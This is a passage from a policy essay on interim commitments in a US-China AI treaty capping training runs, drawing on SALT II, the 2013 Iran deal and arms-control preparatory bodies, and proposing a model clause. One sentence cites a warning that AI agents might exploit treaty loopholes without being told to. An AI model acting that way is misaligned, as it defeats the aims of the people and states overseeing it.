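SALT II shows that a political promise can last much longer than the people who make it expect. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits for missiles carrying several warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never returned to the treaty.

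Carter promised that the United States would nevertheless observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran for president, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 his administration chose to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over the limit.

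Neither country followed the treaty completely. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 launchers and bombers at signature and never cut them to the treaty's limit of 2,250. The Reagan administration accused it of testing a new type of missile that the treaty banned, and of encrypting its missile test data, which made the tests harder to monitor. The promise worked better at holding forces near existing levels than at producing the cuts the treaty required.

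Reagan announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions. On November 28 the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by putting into service its 131st bomber equipped to carry cruise missiles. By then the two countries had observed the main limits for more than seven years. Even if the treaty had entered into force, it would have expired at the end of 1985.

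Each government could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite and could match a violation within a few years. Neither expected a few extra launchers to decide a war. A similar promise about training runs would be harder to keep, because the gain from cheating could be larger and the chance of detection smaller.

### A freeze in exchange for benefits

The interim nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers concluded in Geneva on November 24, 2013, rewarded restraint while negotiators worked on a longer agreement. The parties called it the Joint Plan of Action and described its measures as voluntary. It was not attached to a signed treaty, and even the final 2015 deal was a political commitment. Its structure is still useful because it gave each side something to lose while negotiations continued.

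For six months, Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, a level suited to power reactors but well below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons. It would dilute half of its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent and convert the rest into a form harder to enrich further. It would also stop installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and halt important work on a reactor at Arak.

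In return, the six powers would release $4.2 billion of Iranian money held abroad and suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, car making and trade in gold. Iran received the money in installments, some of which depended on progress in diluting its stock. If Iran had stopped complying, the powers could have withheld the remaining payments.

IAEA inspectors could visit the two enrichment plants every day, and the agency reported each month on whether Iran was keeping its promises. This frequent checking caught problems early. In November 2014 the agency reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new model of centrifuge, and Iran stopped after the United States objected.

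The deal took effect on January 20, 2014, eight weeks after the parties concluded it, because experts first had to settle the details. The parties extended it several times, and the 2015 deal replaced it in January 2016. Iran kept its main commitments for those two years. The agency already had inspectors in Iran and a baseline of declared sites, and the six powers could offer substantial relief from existing sanctions.

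An AI version might trade a pause in large training runs for access to advanced American chips. A country that was shipped the chips could keep them after resuming training, but renting it time on chips in another country would be closer to Iran's installments, since the supplier could cut off access the same day.

### Preparatory bodies

Signatories set up a preparatory commission to hire staff, write procedures and test equipment so that verification can start soon after the treaty enters into force. The commission does not restrain anyone. Signatories normally create it through a separate resolution, which takes effect at once because it does not need ratification.

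Governments created the Chemical Weapons Convention's preparatory commission when they met in Paris to sign the treaty in January 1993, and it began work in The Hague the next month. Over four years its staff trained inspectors, chose their equipment and drafted the forms on which governments would declare their chemicals. The commission left some disputes over procedures unresolved, but when the convention entered into force in April 1997, the new OPCW took over its staff and their work, and inspections began that June.

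The test-ban treaty's commission has done even more, partly because signatories created it as long ago as November 1996. It has since built most of a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions through vibrations in the ground, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. The stations already send data to an international center, "on a testing and provisional basis", as the UN Security Council put it in 2016. But inspectors will have no right to visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

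Such a body may also help a treaty get ratified. According to Physics Today's *US seeks to ensure continued moratorium on nuclear tests*, the lack of a reliable monitoring system was a significant factor in the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999. In 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry pointed out that the monitoring network had detected North Korea's latest test. The Senate has still not approved the treaty, so better monitoring may remove one objection without being enough by itself.

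A preparatory commission for an AI treaty could begin testing ways to verify what chips are doing. It could also receive cryptographic fingerprints that show when a model existed.

### How the instruments compare

This section includes these cases because they resemble the choices that drafters of an AI treaty would face. The cases are too few and too different to show how often each instrument succeeds. They also don't show what would have happened without the instruments, because several governments had other reasons for restraint.

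How well states kept their promises seems to have depended less on legal force than on verification and how much a government stood to gain by breaking its word. Syria hid part of its program despite a binding obligation, while SALT II's main limits held for seven years even though it was never binding as a treaty.

| Instrument and case | Legal force | Speed | Verification | Observance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
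| Provisional application: New START, 2010 | Binding | From signature | Satellites, notices and site diagrams, but no inspections | No limits on weapons applied yet, so there was little to break |
| Provisional application: Syria, 2013 | Binding, though on an unusual legal basis | At once, with inspections 17 days later | Inspectors with access to any site | Syria gave up its declared weapons but concealed others |
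| Standstill: SALT I, 1972 | Unclear | From signature | Satellites | Apparently good for just over four months |
| Agreed definition: test ban, 2016 | Interprets the interim duty without adding to it | 20 years after the treaty opened for signature | A worldwide monitoring network | No evidence of an effect, since the five powers had already stopped testing |
| Political promise: test moratorium, 1958 to 1961 | None | Within days of the opening of talks | No inspections, though large tests were easy to detect | Collapsed after 34 months, following secret preparations |
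| Political promise: SALT II, 1979 to 1986 | None beyond the interim duty | By announcement | Satellites | Main limits held for seven years, with disputes and without the planned cuts |
| Freeze for benefits: Iran, 2013 to 2016 | None | Eight weeks after the deal | Daily access to enrichment plants and monthly reports | Largely good for two years |
| Preparatory body: Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 to 1997 | Organizes preparations without limiting weapons | About a month after signing began | Built the capacity to inspect | Inspections began within about two months of entry into force |

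## Whether an AI treaty should contain explicit interim commitments

Governments have promised restraint from the day of signature before, so the drafters of an AI treaty could do the same. Whether they should is harder to settle, because a promise that starts early also costs something early. The case for explicit commitments goes like this:

1. The interim duty is too vague to settle which training runs a signatory may allow.
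2. AI can change so much between signature and entry into force that unrestrained development could spoil the treaty.
3. Other governments can monitor a specific promise more easily than a general duty.
4. Drafters should therefore write specific promises for that period.

### Testing the premises

Article 18 has problems besides vagueness. If Bradley's narrow reading is right, the article fairly clearly allows an ordinary large training run between signing and entry into force. A government that wanted to prevent such a run would need an explicit promise under this reading, just as it would under a vaguer one.

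Vague wording also lets two governments sign even if they disagree about whether signing bars large training runs, as long as nobody raises the matter. An explicit clause would bring the disagreement into the negotiations, where it might prevent a treaty. But the same disagreement would do more damage if it emerged after one side had started a run in good faith.

How much AI changes between signing and entry into force depends on how long ratification takes. There would be little to restrain if both governments ratified within a month of signing, but AI would change substantially over ten or twenty months. Delay also makes the treaty harder to verify, according to Scher (2025) in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI proposal. Inspectors can keep track of researchers while people do most AI research, but once AI systems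 do most of it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is running such systems on research problems, which Scher considers much harder.

The claim about monitoring is the weakest of the three. A breach of a specific promise is easier to judge, because a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP plainly exceeds a limit of 10^27, but it is not necessarily easier to observe, since nobody outside a data center can count the operations. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call verification essential but describe the science as nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Promises about large building sites and published models avoid this problem because anyone can see a breach.

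The argument also assumes that governments would still sign a treaty with these promises in it, and most of the objections attack that assumption.

### What early restraint could cost

If a government must halt its companies' largest runs on the day it signs, it has good reason to finish its domestic debate first. Article 18 does not apply before signature, so developers could use the delay to rush to finish their runs. The leaders concerned are also reluctant. Presidents Trump and Xi had both rejected a slowdown shortly before their September 2026 meeting, according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

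The size of this drawback depends on what the promise requires. A state gives up little by declaring its largest data centers, since rivals probably know where they are. A limit near the size of the largest existing training run would stop a handful of projects, whereas the MIRI cap would stop every leading developer. Drafters should expect some governments to delay anyway.

Early restraint could also make ratification seem less urgent. The main limits of SALT II held for seven years without a Senate vote, and senators who already have most of what a treaty offers can leave it unratified. This would be a poor outcome for AI, because the interim version would have no inspectors. An expiry date restores some of the pressure to ratify, but Finke warns that a fixed end date also gives outside interests a date to organize their lobbying around. Drafters can add to the pressure by reserving something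 each side wants, such as the right to inspect, for the treaty itself.

Legislators may object that the promise takes effect before they have voted. In a 2012 statement published by the United Nations, Australia's government said that provisional application "does not sit comfortably" with its parliament's scrutiny of treaties. In the United States, the best answer is probably for Congress to pass a law before signature that approves the interim promises and gives the president the missing power over private training runs. Passing the law might take as long as ratification, but it would not need two thirds of the Senate.

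#### Cheating without inspectors

If two countries agree to stop training and nobody can check, a country that complies falls behind one that cheats. This is a strong objection to an interim limit as low as the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a training run on even a small hidden cluster could exceed it within weeks.

A higher interim limit, such as 10^27 FLOP, would be harder to break in secret. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find, would need about 3.2 years to perform that much computation. To do it within a year, a violator would have to hide about 32,000 H100s. Drafters could therefore base the interim limit on how much computation a hidden site could perform before the treaty takes effect, and delay the lower limit, which is based on danger, until inspectors arrive.

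This does not prevent cheating at a known site, where training looks much like serving customers. Companies could reduce that problem by voluntarily contracting to admit embedded evaluators before any treaty was in force. Leicht and Singer describe a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for such evaluators, who would be independent and have access to a company's internal models, logs and communications. But if only American companies admitted them, the United States would still have to trust China to show restraint.

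#### The leader and the follower

Suppose the largest American run before signature used 2 × 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese run used 5 × 10^26. A limit of 2 × 10^27 would let American companies repeat their largest run, and Chinese critics could say that the treaty protected the American lead. According to Forlini, many in China already saw the September calls for a slowdown that way. A limit of 10^27 would let China double its largest run but prevent the leading American companies from repeating theirs, and American critics could say that the treaty helped China catch up.

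Any numerical limit would favor some countries over others, so negotiators would have to bargain over it. Having no limit also favors whichever country has more chips and fewer scruples. In Leicht and Singer's article, Singer suggests that Beijing's opposition may soften if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would make a limit easier to negotiate but would not make it fairer.

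#### What a list leaves out

Lawyers often read a list of prohibitions as permission for everything else. A government that promised only to avoid training runs above 10^27 FLOP could cite the list to defend approving ten smaller runs, or a modest-sized model that automated AI research. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI agents and international law, lists loophole exploitation as a hurdle for AI agreements and warns that AI agents might find loopholes whether or not a state had told them to.

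Drafters can answer the legal point by stating that the list is incomplete and does not change the interim duty. In practice, officials under commercial pressure will still check a proposed run only against the list, so it should at least cover the obvious evasions.

### A treaty that binds on signature

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the treaty bound states as soon as they signed, or within a few weeks. There would be one set of rules instead of two, and no period in which a legislature could put off ratifying the treaty. Scher also argues for speed because a government that knew inspectors would start collecting chips in a year might use that time to set up a secret data center.

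For a treaty that only required reporting, entry into force on signature is the better solution, as the 1988 agreement on missile launches suggests. It works less well for a strict cap on training. If legislatures approved the text before signature, they would debate it in public for months while no government owed any restraint, and developers would know exactly what limits were coming. Inspections would also have to start without staff, agreed methods or a list of sites.

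Governments could combine the two approaches by signing a short freeze that binds them at once and taking longer over the treaty with the inspections and lower caps. An interim clause does the same thing within a single text. It is worth including if ratification will probably take more than a few months, provided that it requires little that other countries cannot check.

### An illustrative clause

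The following clause is for a treaty that caps training, with the United States and China as its main signatories. It uses the invented figures above for the two countries' largest training runs.

1. This article applies from the day on which the United States and China have both signed this treaty and confirmed in writing that their laws allow them to carry out this article. It applies to any other signatory once that signatory gives the same confirmation.
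2. No signatory shall start a training run that its developer expects to exceed 10^27 FLOP, or take any run past that amount, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Successive runs on one model count as a single run.
3. No signatory shall publish the parameters of a model that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
4. Within 45 days, each signatory shall declare to the others every existing or planned site for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, with its location, power supply and capacity. Linked sites count as one. Each signatory shall update its declaration every 90 days.
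5. Construction may continue at declared sites. No signatory shall build a site of this size that it has not declared, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
6. Nothing in paragraph 2 prevents tests of an existing model. A developer may also train an existing model with up to 10^25 FLOP in total to repair a safety fault or a security flaw, if its government notifies the other signatories within seven days.
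7. Within 30 days, the signatories shall set up a preparatory technical commission to receive declarations and test methods of verification. A signatory shall answer any question from another through the commission within five days.
8. This article ends when the treaty enters into force, or otherwise after twelve months. It renews for six months, at most twice, unless the United States or China objects at least four months before the end.
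9. A signatory may leave this article by giving the others four months' written notice, with reasons. It shall observe the article until the four months have passed.
10. This article does not list every act that would defeat the object and purpose of this treaty, and it permits no act merely by leaving it out.

### Reasons for the wording

The clause is a form of provisional application. The written confirmation in paragraph 1 prevents a president from promising a halt that only Congress can order. It could also delay the clause's start, and if Congress refused to act, the clause would never take effect and the signatories would be left with only Article 18.

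Paragraph 2 counts FLOP because a developer can estimate them before a run begins. Leicht and Singer's article lists other ways to define a slower pace, such as by what models can do or by how a company divides its resources between serving existing models and developing new ones. These measures might track danger better, but two rival governments would find them harder to apply. Counting successive runs together closes the loophole in the MIRI draft's per-run limits.

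Because paragraph 2 stops new models above the threshold, the ban on publication in paragraph 3 mainly covers models that developers finished before signature and have kept private. There is a good argument for a lower threshold for publication, since nobody can take back a published model. But a lower threshold would most affect companies such as China's DeepSeek, which routinely publish their models' parameters, and China might then refuse to sign.

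The declaration threshold of 10,000 H100s is far above the 16 in the MIRI draft. Governments could not find every cluster of 16 within 45 days, and a rival could not check a complete list. A rival could probably check a list of the largest sites against its own satellite pictures. Construction continues at those sites because halting it would require states to give up more when they sign, and because inspectors could later monitor the finished buildings. This is dangerous because both countries will have more chips than they started with if the treaty collapses.

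Paragraph 6 makes an exception for repairs because an American model that took 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train is already over the limit, and its developer could not otherwise lawfully repair it. The MIRI draft would let its technical body approve exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. No such body has that power before entry into force, so the clause uses a fixed allowance of 10^25 FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100s would use up in about 28 hours. Developers might pass off an improvement as a repair, but the allowance is too small for them to improve the model very much.

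The commission could test methods of limiting or checking how chips are used on volunteers' data centers, but it would have no right to inspect anyone else's. One method that Scher describes restricts the flow of data between groups of chips. This makes a large training run very inefficient because the groups must keep exchanging results. Answering users' questions needs far less communication between them. In another method, a data center's owner records the work its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. Both methods are at an early stage, and better techniques for training across distant sites could defeat the first.

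### How much notice before leaving

| Agreement | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 12 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months |
| START I, 1991 | 6 months |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 4 months |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days |

The MIRI draft's 12-month notice period for withdrawal suits a treaty in force, when a withdrawing state has chip clusters to give up. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches inside the clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. A state that has signed a treaty not yet in force has accepted none of this. Twelve months could also be longer than ratification takes, as it would have been with New START, so a government that changed its mind on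 the first day could not leave before the treaty entered into force. Many governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

Finke's four months are a better fit because a run of 10^27 FLOP would take slightly less time than that at a site with 100,000 H100s. The remaining signatory could use the time to prepare a run of its own. The leaving state could prepare too, as the Soviet Union secretly did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but its rival would know.

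The expiry date needs the same warning period. Otherwise, a signatory could let the clause lapse and leave in the last month with almost no notice, so the clause renews automatically unless someone objects four months before it expires. It can renew only twice, for a total of two years, so that a legislature cannot rely on it forever. Finke suggests five years and a two-year extension for a full agreement, which would be far too long for a promise without inspections.

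### A large run announced after eight months

Suppose countries A and B sign the treaty on March 1, 2028, and confirm the same day that their laws allow them to carry out the clause. On November 1, before B's legislature has voted on the treaty, A announces that one of its companies will begin a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP on December 1. The company will use a declared site with a million H100s, which could finish the run in about 58 days, near the end of January.

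Under Article 18 alone, the two governments would argue about whether the run would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If A had not ratified, it could end its obligation by stating in a letter that it did not intend to become a party, and the run could start on schedule.

Under the clause, the run would be a breach from its first day, because the company expects it to reach five times the limit. B would not have to show that the run was dangerous or guess at A's motives. A could not easily defend the run as a security repair, because it would be 500 times the allowance. Dividing it into ten stages would not help either, because the stages would still count as one run, although ten separate models of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each would be lawful.

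A's lawful course would be to give notice on November 1 and wait until March 1, 2029, which is also the day the clause would expire if A objected to renewal. The delay would give B's legislature time to vote and B's companies time to prepare. If A went ahead in December anyway, B could cite a serious breach and stop observing the clause toward A, without first proving that A had violated Article 18.

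The clause would delay the run by three months and deprive A of a head start, but it would not stop a determined government. Both countries could be training from March. Withdrawing from the clause would not end A's interim duty, so the argument about what "defeat" means would resume unless A also sent its letter.

The clause would help much less if A said nothing. B would see a busy, declared data center and could ask the commission what the center was doing. A would have five days to reply and could say that the center was serving customers, but B could not go inside to check.

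### Starting in stages or at a danger point

Scher and colleagues sketch a more gradual, staged path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then make confidential disclosures every year, and would negotiate a training ban only after that.

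Starting with disclosures requires little at first and gives each government time to learn whether the other's information is reliable. A government that rejected the clause above might accept the disclosures. But the early stages do not limit training and have no deadlines, so countries could exchange accurate reports about ever larger training runs for years. The long warning would also give anyone who expected a ban time to hide some chips.

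Finke considers a similar two-stage model, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed countries mainly to research, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, he proposes that restrictions apply from the first stage and that only the conditions for relaxing them be negotiated later. The interim clause follows the same logic by combining early disclosure with a limit that is already in force.

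Another proposal ties restraint to danger rather than to the dates of a treaty. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a convention for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month from that point and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and related issues, such as new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models.

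Such a promise requires nothing until the panel acts, so a government could make it more easily than it could accept an immediate limit. It would also apply whether or not a legislature had finished considering a treaty. Forethought argues that a leader more than a month ahead would keep its lead, and would face less risk that anxious rivals would steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack.

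A month is short, though, and Forethought acknowledges that even that might be too long if the leader's advantage were small. Choosing the moment would be harder. In Leicht and Singer's article, Leicht reports that some people already see the beginnings of AI systems improving themselves. Two honest panels might therefore disagree about whether the threshold had passed. If the United States was ahead, it would have reason to prefer a late declaration, and China an early one.

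Drafters could, for example, add a trigger to the interim clause that would stop all training runs above 10^26 FLOP for a month if experts from both countries agreed that AI systems were doing most of the work of AI research. This would cover the danger that a FLOP limit is most likely to miss. But either government could block the pause through the experts it appointed, so the trigger could supplement the fixed limit but not safely replace it.
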